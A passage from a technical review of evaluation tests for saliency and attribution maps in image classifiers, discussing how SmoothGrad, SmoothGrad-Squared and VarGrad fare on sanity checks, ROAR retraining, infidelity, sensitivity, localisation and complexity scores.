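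However, most of the differences between methods remained after the correction. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to about 0.34 in VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to about 0.46 in ResNet-18. The kind of noise that SmoothGrad removes seems to explain a minor part of the gap. This fits the analysis by Sixt and colleagues, in which modified rules lose information about late layers for reasons unrelated to noise.

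Hedström and colleagues also proposed a version without SSIM. It measures the complexity of a map by the entropy of its histogram, which is high when the attribution values spread evenly over many bins. The score is the relative rise in entropy after complete randomisation. With $\xi$ for the entropy, and with $A_f$ and $A_g$ again for the maps of the trained and random networks,

$$\frac{\xi(A_g) - \xi(A_f)}{\xi(A_f)}$$

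This avoids giving unrelated noise a good score just because it is unrelated. However, a histogram does not record where the values are, so shuffling all the pixels of a map would not change its score.

Researchers still use these tests in several forms. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists both the weight test and the input-shift test. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which covers satellite and aerial images, uses the entropy version and a score based on the SSIM between maps for the target class and another class. The second score is a numerical test similar to the 2017 comparison of cats with dogs, but unrelated noise would again do very well on it.

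Few of these studies applied SmoothGrad to anything other than the plain gradient. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) applied it to Integrated Gradients, and shows that the maps change when a network has learned random labels, both with and without SmoothGrad. In its weight randomisation test, the maps changed for every method that does not modify gradients. It includes DeepLIFT in this group, although DeepLIFT changes the backward pass. DeepLIFT's response agrees with the earlier result from Sixt and colleagues.

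### Tests with deliberate bugs

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) introduced the kinds of faults a developer might want to find. They tested about fifteen attribution methods, including SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, all three applied to the plain gradient. The paper describes SmoothGrad-Squared as the square of the SmoothGrad map, which would differ from the average of squared maps, so some caution is needed with its scores for that variant.

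To test one fault, a misleading background, researchers pasted birds onto skies and dogs onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned to use them. A faithful map should therefore highlight the background, but such a map would look bad by the 2017 criterion of coherence, which favours highlights on the object.

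One study compared each method's maps with two reference maps. The first is a mask that gives all importance to the background and none to the animal. The second multiplies this mask by the method's own attributions for the background alone. The study also gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on digits and compared its maps with those from a network trained on clothing. Low similarity is desirable in this test because it would alert a user that the inputs don't match the training data.

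| Method | Background: SSIM with plain mask | Background: SSIM with weighted mask | Wrong network: SSIM | Wrong network: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.001 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.69 | −0.003 |
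| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

SmoothGrad made essentially no difference to the plain gradient's score for the misleading background, since the gap of 0.01 is smaller than the standard error of either score. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad came first on the weighted mask and last on the other. A method's score on the weighted mask partly reflects its consistency with itself, so VarGrad's 0.98 is not strong evidence that it was best at finding the fault.

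With the wrong network, SmoothGrad lowered the visual similarity from 0.70 to 0.54, and it also lowered the similarity with two other mismatched networks, one for birds and dogs and one for ImageNet. This is the best result for wrapping in the study, and SSIM's bias in favor of noisy maps does not readily explain it, since smoothing should have raised the similarity. The rank correlation was already zero for the plain gradient, which left no room for improvement. For SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad it was 0.37, perhaps because squares and variances ignore signs and follow the outline of the clothing in either network.

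Adebayo and colleagues got clearer results from two more faults. They first flipped the labels of 10% of the training pictures. No method's maps distinguished a mislabelled picture from the same picture with its correct label, and SSIM between the two maps ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. They then repeated the weight test on VGG-16. Guided Backprop, Deconvolution, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and some versions of LRP did not respond to changes in the higher layers, which agrees with the proofs by Sixt and colleagues. A developer who accidentally reset those layers would not notice it from these maps.

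Finally, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw pictures with the model's predicted labels and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. For a sound model, the median rating was 4 with either plain gradient or SmoothGrad maps and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For the model that relied on backgrounds, the median was 2 with plain gradient or SmoothGrad maps and 3 with Integrated Gradients. About 40% of participants said that SmoothGrad's maps for the sound model highlighted what they expected, against 30% for the plain gradient, but a difference of this size could easily be chance in such a small group. When a faulty model gave wrong labels, participants rejected it because of the labels and rarely because of the maps. However, they could recognise dog breeds themselves, and Adebayo and colleagues noted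 that people might rely more on maps in a task they know nothing about.

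## Removing pixels and retraining the model

If an attribution map ranks pixels well, removing the top-ranked pixels should remove most of the information a classifier needs to recognise the image. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They applied it to three base methods with and without SmoothGrad. Ordinary SmoothGrad worsened the scores of two methods and improved the third, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad improved all three by a large margin. Later work casts doubt on how to interpret both results.

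### How the test works

ROAR has four steps:

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution map for every picture in the training and test sets.
2. Rank the pixels of each picture by attribution and replace the top share, say 90%, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new classifier of the same design, from random starting weights, on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.

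A lower accuracy means a better ranking, because the new classifier could not find the lost information anywhere else.

Retraining takes a lot of computation, but without it the test can mislead. A network that has never seen pictures covered in flat colour may fail on them even if the missing pixels didn't help it classify the pictures. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 scores 76.68% on intact pictures. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a retrained one reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the pictures rather than from lost information.

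They also checked the test on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label. They ranked the features in exactly the wrong order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked reasonable. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed 75% of the features and only the four informative ones remained.

The main experiment used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes). The base methods were the plain gradient, Guided Backprop, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and 25 steps. For each, Hooker and colleagues tested a single map and three ways of combining 15 noisy maps: the mean, the mean of the squares and the variance. They added two rankings that don't depend on the network, one random and one from a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector.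 They removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and trained five networks on each altered dataset. They also ran a reverse test that keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest. The two tests required 540 altered datasets in total.

### Results for each base method

The network's accuracy on intact pictures is 66.65% on Birdsnap and 84.54% on Food-101. When it is retrained with a random 90% of the pixels removed, its accuracy falls to 38.12% and 68.37%. Removing the 90% that the Sobel filter ranks highest instead gives 44.33% and 69.58%. The table shows the accuracy after removing the 90% of pixels that each attribution method ranks highest, so lower is better.

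| Dataset and base method | Single map | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birdsnap, plain gradient | 56.08 | 65.02 | 12.40 | 9.23 |
| Birdsnap, Integrated Gradients | 60.30 | 64.54 | 14.93 | 16.43 |
| Birdsnap, Guided Backprop | 59.76 | 47.71 | 5.21 | 5.20 |
| Food-101, plain gradient | 78.36 | 83.14 | 8.34 | 15.69 |
| Food-101, Integrated Gradients | 80.87 | 82.90 | 27.81 | 25.15 |
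| Food-101, Guided Backprop | 75.69 | 69.19 | 24.95 | 23.88 |

All three base methods do worse than random removal at this level. Wrapping the gradient in SmoothGrad makes it do even worse. On Birdsnap, with 90% of the pixels removed, the retrained network comes within two points of its score on intact pictures. SmoothGrad also makes Integrated Gradients worse. It improves Guided Backprop by 12 points on Birdsnap, but Guided Backprop still does worse than random removal.

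The pattern is the same on ImageNet. SmoothGrad did worse than a single map for the gradient and Integrated Gradients. It improved Guided Backprop, lowering accuracy after retraining from 70.38% to 64.93%, but this was still slightly worse than the 63.53% for random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared lowered accuracy from 66.75% to 11.09% for the gradient, from 68.20% to 29.41% for Integrated Gradients and from 70.38% to 15.53% for Guided Backprop.

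Hooker and colleagues concluded that ordinary SmoothGrad is less accurate than a random ranking, but their results are slightly more favorable to it. With 10% or 30% of the pixels removed, SmoothGrad applied to Guided Backprop beat random removal on both Birdsnap and Food-101. At 10% on Birdsnap, for example, the retrained model's accuracy fell to 54.67%, compared with 60.11% for random removal.

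The base method still matters for the squared variant. Guided Backprop gave the best result on Birdsnap, and the gradient was best on the other two datasets. The Birdsnap result is a reason for caution about what ROAR measures, because Guided Backprop's maps hardly depend on the class being explained. If a map just covered the bird, removing the pixels it highlights would remove the evidence about the species, but the map wouldn't explain why the network predicted one species rather than another.

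The 2017 paper does not describe SmoothGrad-Squared, but Hooker and colleagues report that it was the default in the open-source SmoothGrad code. Someone who ran that code unchanged would have used a method whose ROAR score is nearly the opposite of the published formula's.

### Ranking by sign or by size

Squaring matters partly because of how ROAR ranks pixels. Suppose four pixels have attributions of +3, +0.1, −0.1 and −3. A signed ranking removes them in that order, so the pixel with −3 goes last, even if its large negative attribution marks it as important. A ranking by absolute value would remove it among the first two.

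The reverse test suggests that this happened on a large scale. Removing the top 90% leaves the 10% with the lowest signed values, while the reverse test leaves the 10% with the highest. On Birdsnap, these two sets of pixels proved about equally informative:

| Map | Accuracy with the lowest 10% left | Accuracy with the highest 10% left |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 56.08 | 57.51 |
| SmoothGrad on the gradient | 65.02 | 64.64 |
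| Integrated Gradients | 60.30 | 62.64 |
| SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients | 64.54 | 65.36 |
| Guided Backprop | 59.76 | 62.59 |
| SmoothGrad on Guided Backprop | 47.71 | 52.86 |

SmoothGrad moved more of the useful pixels to the top and bottom of the gradient's ranking. This worsens its result on ROAR, because the lowest-ranked pixels stay in the image, but improves its result on the reverse test. For Guided Backprop, the results are reversed. Hooker and colleagues gave the reverse test little weight because most methods scored within a narrow range on it. Even so, these opposite results make it hard to accept the ROAR figures as evidence that averaging damages the gradient.

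To measure the effect of squaring alone, Hooker and colleagues squared single maps without adding noise or averaging. Squaring ranks pixels by absolute value. All three base methods went from worse than random removal to slightly better, with Guided Backprop's score improving by 8.43% at the highest removal level. Squaring alone does not account for accuracies of 5% or 12%.

### Why averaging squares might help

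Squaring each noisy map also keeps positive and negative values from cancelling in the average. Hooker and colleagues observed that for many images the mean gradient is much smaller than the mean squared gradient. SmoothGrad-Squared's map is the squared mean plus the variance, so for these images it is close to VarGrad, which is the variance alone. SmoothGrad-Squared, which did so well on ROAR, therefore mostly measures the fluctuation that SmoothGrad was meant to remove.

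That leaves the question of why a single squared map does so much worse than an average of 15. A plausible reason is that one square is a poor estimate of how strongly a derivative fluctuates. If the derivative at a pixel is Gaussian across noisy copies, with mean 0 and variance $v$, the average of $n$ independent squares has mean $v$ and standard deviation

$$v\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

For one square, this is 1.41 times $v$, so two neighbouring pixels with the same $v$ can rank far apart. For 15 squares it is 0.37 times $v$, so neighbours with similar $v$ get similar ranks, and the top pixels form connected regions instead of speckle. This agrees with what Hooker and colleagues saw in the altered pictures, where SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects while other methods removed scattered pixels. They left the questions of why this happens and why it is beneficial to future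 research.

Methods that highlight connected regions have an advantage in this test that doesn't depend on the network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two kinds of random removal on CUB-200, another set of bird photographs. Removing 90% of each picture as scattered pixels left an accuracy of 61.95%, while removing the same share as a single rectangle left 5.33%. At 50%, the accuracies were 70.99% and 28.15%. A network can fill in small gaps from neighbouring pixels, but not if the whole bird is missing.

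Song and colleagues then blurred finished attribution maps slightly before ranking the pixels. The blur doesn't use the network, so it cannot add information about it, yet it improved the mean ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. They illustrated the problem with two-pixel images in which each pixel is set by a coin flip and the label equals the first pixel. Suppose a map correctly identifies the pixel that is important to each model, and for half of the models this is the second pixel. Removing the identified pixel then removes the information about the label only half of the time. A fixed map that always ranks the first pixel highest removes that information every time, so it gets a better score even though it contains no information about any model.

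Across attribution methods, a simple measure of the removed region's patchiness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. Connectedness is therefore a good candidate for the unexplained part of SmoothGrad-Squared's gain. The gain could still be genuine, because a map that accurately outlines an object also produces a connected region. Separating the two explanations would require comparing SmoothGrad-Squared with similarly shaped regions chosen without using the network. The controls used by Hooker and colleagues don't allow this comparison, because random pixels are scattered and edges are thin.

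### The removed region can reveal the class

A retrained network can learn from the shape and position of the removed area as well as from the remaining pixels. Suppose the task is to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, so ROAR replaces the object's pixels with a flat colour. The retrained network can then classify the image by which side contains the flat area, so its accuracy stays high and the map gets a bad score.

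Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separated this leak from the information in the pixels. Write $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask that records which pixels are gone, and $x'$ for the altered picture. With $I$ for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, they derived

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

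The left side limits the accuracy of the retrained network. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels provide once the mask is known, which the test should measure. The second is the information the mask provides by itself. The last term could offset the second, but it is zero if the mask is visible in the altered picture, and a fixed filling colour makes the mask almost perfectly visible.

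The leak can be very large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without pixel values. The network reached almost 80% accuracy when the masks came from SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, compared with about 85% for a network given the complete images.

They reduced the leak by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the hole hard to find. They then retrained networks on CIFAR-10 with up to half of the pixels removed, and ranked four versions of Integrated Gradients from best to worst:

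| Filling | Removing the most important pixels first | Removing the least important pixels first |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | Plain, VarGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared, SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad, plain, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad |
| Noisy average of neighbours | SmoothGrad, plain, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad | SmoothGrad, plain, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad |

When the removed pixels are filled with the mean colour, as in ROAR, ordinary SmoothGrad ranks worst in one removal order and best in the other. With the new filling it ranks best in both, so the leak seems to explain its poor result on this dataset. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad rank below plain Integrated Gradients in all four rankings, including the one that follows ROAR's procedure. The huge gains that Hooker and colleagues found on larger photographs did not appear here.

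With the new filling, the rank correlation between the rankings from the two removal orders rose from −0.01 to 0.61 over all eight methods that Rong and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. On Food-101 it rose only from −0.26 to 0.26, so the ranking there still depends heavily on the order of removal. The filling doesn't solve the problem of connected regions either. When Song and colleagues repeated their blurring experiment with it, blurring improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

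### A different model and redundant pixels

ROAR scores a map by removing the pixels it marks and training a new model, but the map describes the original model. For example, a network might identify birds only by colour, even though the beak would work just as well. A faithful map marks the coloured feathers. When those are removed, the new network learns to use the beak and does just as well, so the faithful map gets a poor score. A map that marks both the feathers and the beak would score better, although the original network did not use the beak.

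Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the retrained network is a different one, but argued that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. This is reasonable if the original network uses most of the available evidence, but the drop shows only that the pixels contained information about the label. The score is also an average over a dataset, so, as *Unifying VXAI* points out, it doesn't assess the explanation of any particular picture. It also depends on the network as well as the attribution method. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) reports that in a variant of ROAR, gradient maps did considerably better on networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations, small changes designed to fool them.

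The pixels in the bird example are redundant, so accuracy may not fall until every pixel carrying the same information is gone. Hooker and colleagues removed pixels at several levels, hoping to see a sudden drop when this happens. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, showed why that may not be enough to compare methods. Suppose two pictures from different classes differ by 1 at one pixel, by 2 at another, and hardly at all at a third. One map gives these pixels importances of 1, 2 and 0, and another gives them 2, 1 and 0. Either difference is enough to tell the pictures apart, so accuracy falls only after both pixels are gone, and the two maps get the same score even though only the first ranks the pixels correctly.

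Despite these objections, Sarpong and Commey describe retraining as "one of the more defensible faithfulness criteria" because it controls for unfamiliar inputs. They also note that it has been limited to small experiments because it requires so much computation.

### The 2025 re-examination

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that ROAR's treatment of signs distorts its results. They point out that pixels with negative attributions are often evidence for another class. In one of their examples, the negative pixels of a handwritten 7 form a 1. ROAR leaves that stroke in the 7s but removes it from the 1s, where it is positive evidence, so the stroke becomes a reliable sign of a 7 in the altered dataset. Cai and colleagues offer a proof that such pixels become more informative after ROAR's removal step. The proof treats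 the pixels as a single feature that is either present or absent and uses an approximation, so it supports the mechanism but does not show how large the effect is.

They also noted that the 2018 comparison was uneven. Squares and variances have no sign, so SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad were in effect tested differently from ordinary SmoothGrad. This undermines the direct comparison with ordinary SmoothGrad, but it does not explain why SmoothGrad-Squared beat single squared maps, which also had no signs.

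Cai and colleagues then ran both versions of the test on three smaller datasets, with a different network for each. One of the datasets, STL-10, is another set of everyday photographs.

| Dataset | Top 90% removed (lower is better): gradient | Top 90% removed: SmoothGrad | Top 10% kept (higher is better): gradient | Top 10% kept: SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.93 | 89.30 | 94.38 | 97.34 |
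| CIFAR-10 | 74.05 | 84.16 | 72.58 | 83.45 |
| STL-10 | 62.16 | 65.85 | 60.42 | 62.71 |

When the top-ranked pixels are removed, SmoothGrad looks worse than the gradient on every dataset, although the difference on MNIST is within the spread between runs. When those pixels are kept, SmoothGrad looks better on every dataset. The Birdsnap figures show the same pattern.

Cai and colleagues prefer the test that keeps the top pixels, partly because it ranks Integrated Gradients first, SmoothGrad second and the gradient last, as they expected from theory. This reasoning is somewhat circular, since the test is meant to check whether the theory holds in practice. Integrated Gradients may also benefit from the filling, because they replace missing pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses. Because the filling is fixed, the model can still infer the class from the shape of the kept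 region, which raises scores in this version of the test. The results of Rong and colleagues ease the last concern somewhat, because SmoothGrad around Integrated Gradients still ranked first after they reduced this leak of class information.

To keep the test closer to the original model, Cai and colleagues also tried freezing the whole network except its final layer and retraining only that layer, on 10% of the training pictures. The new model therefore relies on the features that the original network computes. They used this version on ImageNet with ResNet-50 and with Swin-T, a transformer for images. The table gives the accuracy after removing the lowest-ranked pixels, so higher is better.

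| Network and share removed | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad on the gradient | Integrated Gradients | Smoothed Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 50% | 38.11 | 32.43 | 31.85 | 50.13 | 56.09 |
| ResNet-50, 90% | 12.98 | 13.06 | 18.08 | 24.74 | 35.61 |
| Swin-T, 50% | 45.39 | 43.26 | 42.01 | 52.03 | 68.54 |
| Swin-T, 90% | 8.01 | 7.35 | 27.32 | 9.92 | 42.92 |

For the gradient, SmoothGrad helps when only a tenth of the pixels remain but slightly hurts when half remain. The signs of the values may again be the cause, since this order removes the largest negative values first. When Cai and colleagues ranked pixels by absolute value and removed the top half, SmoothGrad clearly improved on the gradient. It lowered accuracy, where lower is better, from 27.70% to 18.51% on ResNet-50 and from 49.23% to 24.14% on Swin-T. The same comparison showed no benefit on the three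 smaller networks, with 90% of pixels removed.

Smoothing improves Integrated Gradients the most and most consistently, but the smoothed version differs slightly from applying SmoothGrad to the complete method. It adds fresh noise at each point on the line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the noise-free input and the baseline. Its expected map is therefore exactly the Integrated Gradients map of the smoothed model. It also needs no more gradients than Integrated Gradients, whereas ordinary SmoothGrad repeats the whole calculation for every noisy copy of the input.

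Cai and colleagues suggest that noise helps on Swin-T because it varies the path and so reveals interactions between features that cancel along a straight line. Their example is $f = (x_1 - x_2)^2$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), where Integrated Gradients assigns zero to both features. But at a noisy point on the line, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $2(\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2)$, which averages to zero, so the smoothed method also assigns zero to both features in expectation. Cai and colleagues also suggest that much of the straight line may cross a region where the gradient has saturated. Noise could help there if it moves some points to where the slope is larger, but they did not test whether this happens on Swin-T.

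## Scores computed on trained models

ROAR requires training new networks for every attribution method it tests. Other scores take less computation because they need only the trained network and its attribution maps. Deletion, insertion and infidelity compare a map with how the class score changes when the input changes. Others use only the map and measure how stable it is, where it falls in the image or how concentrated it is. Averaging over noise can improve several of these scores for reasons that have little to do with faithfulness.

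### Deletion and insertion

To compute the deletion score, the user ranks the pixels by attribution and replaces them with a neutral value, such as the mean colour, starting with the most important. Write $x^{(t)}$ for the picture after $t$ of $T$ steps. The score is roughly the area under the curve of class scores:

$$\mathrm{Deletion} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f\big(x^{(t)}\big)$$

A lower deletion score is better, because removing important pixels should reduce the class score quickly. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the most important pixels first, so a higher score is better. Pixel flipping, an older test, follows much the same procedure as deletion.

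These scores use the network that the map is supposed to explain, which avoids one of the main objections to ROAR. But they bring back the problem that retraining was meant to solve, since the class score may fall merely because the altered images differ from the training images.

The shape of the removed or inserted region also matters. Scattered holes create false edges, so they may disrupt a network more than one hole of the same total size. With insertion, a connected patch that contains a whole beak may restore the class score sooner than the same number of scattered pixels. A smoother map could therefore score better on insertion and worse on deletion without being any better or worse at identifying the pixels the network uses.

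### Infidelity

Infidelity depends on the attribution values as well as their order. The user subtracts a random change $I$ from the input and compares the actual drop in the class score with the drop the map predicts. For a map $\Phi$,

$$\mathrm{Infidelity}(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I\cdot\Phi - [f(x) - f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues proposed this score in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (2019). The user chooses the distribution of $I$, and that choice can determine which method scores best.

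Suppose $I$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Finding the map with the lowest infidelity is then a least-squares problem, much like the straight-line fit in C-LIME. Setting the derivative to zero and writing $\varepsilon$ for $-I$ gives

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[I\,(f(x)-f(x-I))\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\, f(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \nabla f_\sigma(x)$$

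The term with $f(x)$ vanishes because $I$ averages to zero, and the last step uses Stein's lemma again. For any network, the best possible map on this version of the test is the expected SmoothGrad map of the plain gradient at the same noise level.

With a different amount of test noise, SmoothGrad can lose badly. Take $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ at $x = 0.5$, where the plain gradient is 1 and SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 1$ gives 0.691:

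| Map | Infidelity with test noise of 1 | Infidelity with test noise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.210 | 0.00005 |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.114 | 0.0037 |

Large changes often push the input below zero, where the ReLU is flat, so a slope below 1 predicts their effect better. Small changes almost never do, so the plain gradient is nearly exact for them. Because the better slope depends on the size of the change, results from a paper that reports only one level of test noise may not hold at other levels.

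Infidelity also penalises maps that are in the wrong units for the metric. For $f(x) = 2x$ at $x = 3$, gradient × input gives 6, which is the right contribution relative to zero. Infidelity treats this 6 as a slope, which implies that changing $x$ by 1 moves the score by 6 instead of 2. Wrapping gradient × input in SmoothGrad does not fix this, because the average has the same units. A fair comparison with the plain gradient requires converting the attributions to the same units first.

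### Sensitivity to small changes

The same 2019 paper proposed max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map when the input moves by at most $r$:

$$\mathrm{Sens}(A, x) = \max_{\lVert\xi\rVert \le r}\big\lVert A(x+\xi) - A(x)\big\rVert$$

Many programs divide the change in the map by the size of the original map. The score measures only stability, so a method that returns the same map for every picture gets zero, the best possible result.

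For any base method, the triangle inequality gives

$$\mathrm{Sens}\big(\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[A(\cdot+\varepsilon)],\, x\big) \le \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\mathrm{Sens}(A,\, x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

The averaged map's sensitivity is at most the average sensitivity of the base method's maps over the noisy copies. It is usually far lower, because changes in different copies partly cancel. This would hold even for a base method that ignored the network, so the lower sensitivity doesn't show whether the base method's maps were any good.

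Sampling error limits the gain. Suppose a derivative's standard deviation across noisy copies is three times its mean, and the program draws fresh noise for every map. Two SmoothGrad maps of the same picture, each averaged over 50 copies, would differ by about 55% of a map's size.

Smoothing can lower sensitivity and infidelity together, and one can say exactly when it does. If the maps from all the noisy copies are judged on how well they predict the responses at the clean input, then

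$$\mathrm{Infidelity}\big(\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[A(x+\varepsilon)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\mathrm{Infidelity}(A(x+\varepsilon))\big] - \mathbb{E}_I\big[\mathrm{Var}_\varepsilon(I\cdot A(x+\varepsilon))\big]$$

The squared error of the averaged map equals the mean squared error of the individual noisy maps minus the variance between them, because a mean square equals a squared mean plus a variance. A typical noisy map may describe the clean input worse than the clean map does, which raises the mean error. Averaging removes the part of that error that comes from disagreement between the noisy maps. Smoothing helps if this reduction is larger than the increase.

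In the ReLU example with $\sigma = 1$ for both kinds of noise, the noisy gradients have an average infidelity of 0.328, worse than the clean gradient's 0.210. Subtracting their variance of 0.213 leaves 0.114 for the averaged gradient. With test noise of 0.2, the same averaging gives worse infidelity than the clean gradient. The formula holds for every base method, but it does not guarantee that the variance term is large enough to make averaging worthwhile, and an error shared by every noisy copy adds nothing to that term.

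### Localisation

Localisation scores measure whether attribution falls on the object. The pointing game uses only the pixel with the largest attribution in each picture and counts a hit if that pixel lies on the object. A related score is the share of total attribution inside the object's outline.

Speckle badly hurts pointing game scores because they depend on a single extreme value. For example, a map might have 10,000 object pixels and 40,000 background pixels, where every derivative has random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and the object's derivatives have a mean of 0.3. The largest absolute value is typically about 4.3 in the background and 4.1 on the object, so the map usually misses. If the noise is independent across 50 copies, averaging reduces these values to about 0.6 and 0.8, and the map usually hits. This is a real improvement if the goal is to detect the mean of 0.3.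 But the score would improve in the same way if the background values were real responses by the network that varied from copy to copy.

An object's outline is also a doubtful reference, since networks may use the background. Several groups therefore join pictures of different classes into a grid and ask whether a map for one class highlights the right picture. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used 2 × 2 grids of ImageNet pictures that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. Write $P_k$ for the sum of the positive attributions in picture $k$, ignoring the negative ones. If the map is for the class in picture 1, its score is

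$$\frac{P_1}{P_1 + P_2 + P_3 + P_4}$$

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform one scores 0.25. Rao and colleagues pointed out that pictures of other classes may also influence the class score. In one of their grids, two pictures showed different species of dog, and features of one dog raised the class score for the other. A faithful map should highlight both dogs, which would lower its score.

DiFull is a stricter test that processes each picture separately and gives it its own classification head. The other pictures then cannot affect that head's score, so any attribution on them is certainly wrong. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), which extends the study that introduced DiFull, shows Grad-CAM wrongly attributing importance to a picture of a butterfly.

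SmoothGrad and the plain gradient get the same DiFull score at the pixels, though. The derivative with respect to a disconnected picture is exactly zero on every noisy copy, so the average is also zero. The test is good at exposing methods that give attribution to disconnected pictures, but its score does not improve when a method reduces speckle inside the correct picture.

### Blurring instead of adding noise

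Rao and colleagues also tried a much simpler kind of smoothing on the finished map, which significantly improved localisation for some methods. Smoothed Integrated Gradients did well in all their grid tests, although the benefit of smoothing varied considerably between network architectures.

The grid formula helps explain this because it discards negative values, so noise in the wrong pictures adds up instead of cancelling. Suppose attributions have a mean of 0.5 in the correct picture and zero in the other three, with noise of standard deviation 1 in all four. The score is then only 0.37. Averaging 25 independent values cuts the standard deviation of the noise to 0.2 and raises the score to 0.68.

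This calculation gives the same result whether the 25 values come from 25 noisy copies or from 25 neighbouring pixels. Blurring a finished map can therefore deliver the same gain without further information from the network. This makes a better localisation score for SmoothGrad weak evidence that averaging over noisy *inputs* caused the improvement. Testing that would require a control, which could be the base method's map blurred to match SmoothGrad's smoothness. If the blurred map did as well or better, most of the benefit would come from cancelling speckle, and the smoothed model would not be needed to explain it.

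Unlike blurring, noise averaging keeps each pixel's derivative separate and can pick up a slope that is missing at the clean input because of saturation. Blurring moves attribution across the edges of objects. In DiFull, it can place a little attribution on a disconnected picture, at the border.

Part of the difference between methods comes from the layer at which they are evaluated, not from smoothing. Grad-CAM has an easier task than the gradient because it stops at a late layer. When Rao and colleagues compared methods at the same layer, the apparent differences between some of them essentially vanished.

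### Complexity

A map counts as simple if a few pixels hold most of the attribution. One common score first converts absolute attributions to shares of the total and then takes their entropy:

$$p_i = \frac{|A_i|}{\sum_j |A_j|}, \qquad \mathrm{Complexity} = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

A map with all its attribution on one pixel scores 0, and a uniform map gets the highest score. Other versions count the pixels above a threshold or measure how unequal the values are.

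SmoothGrad lowers complexity when positive and negative values in the background cancel. Suppose an object covers 20% of a picture, and the derivatives have a mean of 1 on the object and 0 in the background. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, only 27% of the absolute attribution in a single map lies on the object. Averaging 50 copies with independent noise raises that share to 69%. VarGrad averages squared deviations, which cannot cancel because they are never negative.

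None of these scores depends on pixel positions. Shuffling a map's pixels leaves its complexity unchanged, while blurring one bright pixel evenly over 25 pixels raises the entropy from 0 to 3.2. A person would probably still call the blurred spot simple and the shuffled map complex.

### LATEC

The largest comparison of these scores is LATEC, a benchmark from *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024). It covers 17 attribution methods and 20 scores, of which 11 measure faithfulness, 6 robustness and 3 complexity. The data include photographs, medical scans, satellite images, three-dimensional volumes and point clouds. Each kind of data is tested with two convolutional networks and a transformer. This gives 7,560 combinations and about 327,000 maps. Klein and colleagues chose the methods' settings by eye to avoid tuning them to the scores, and compared ranks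 because the raw scores have no common scale.

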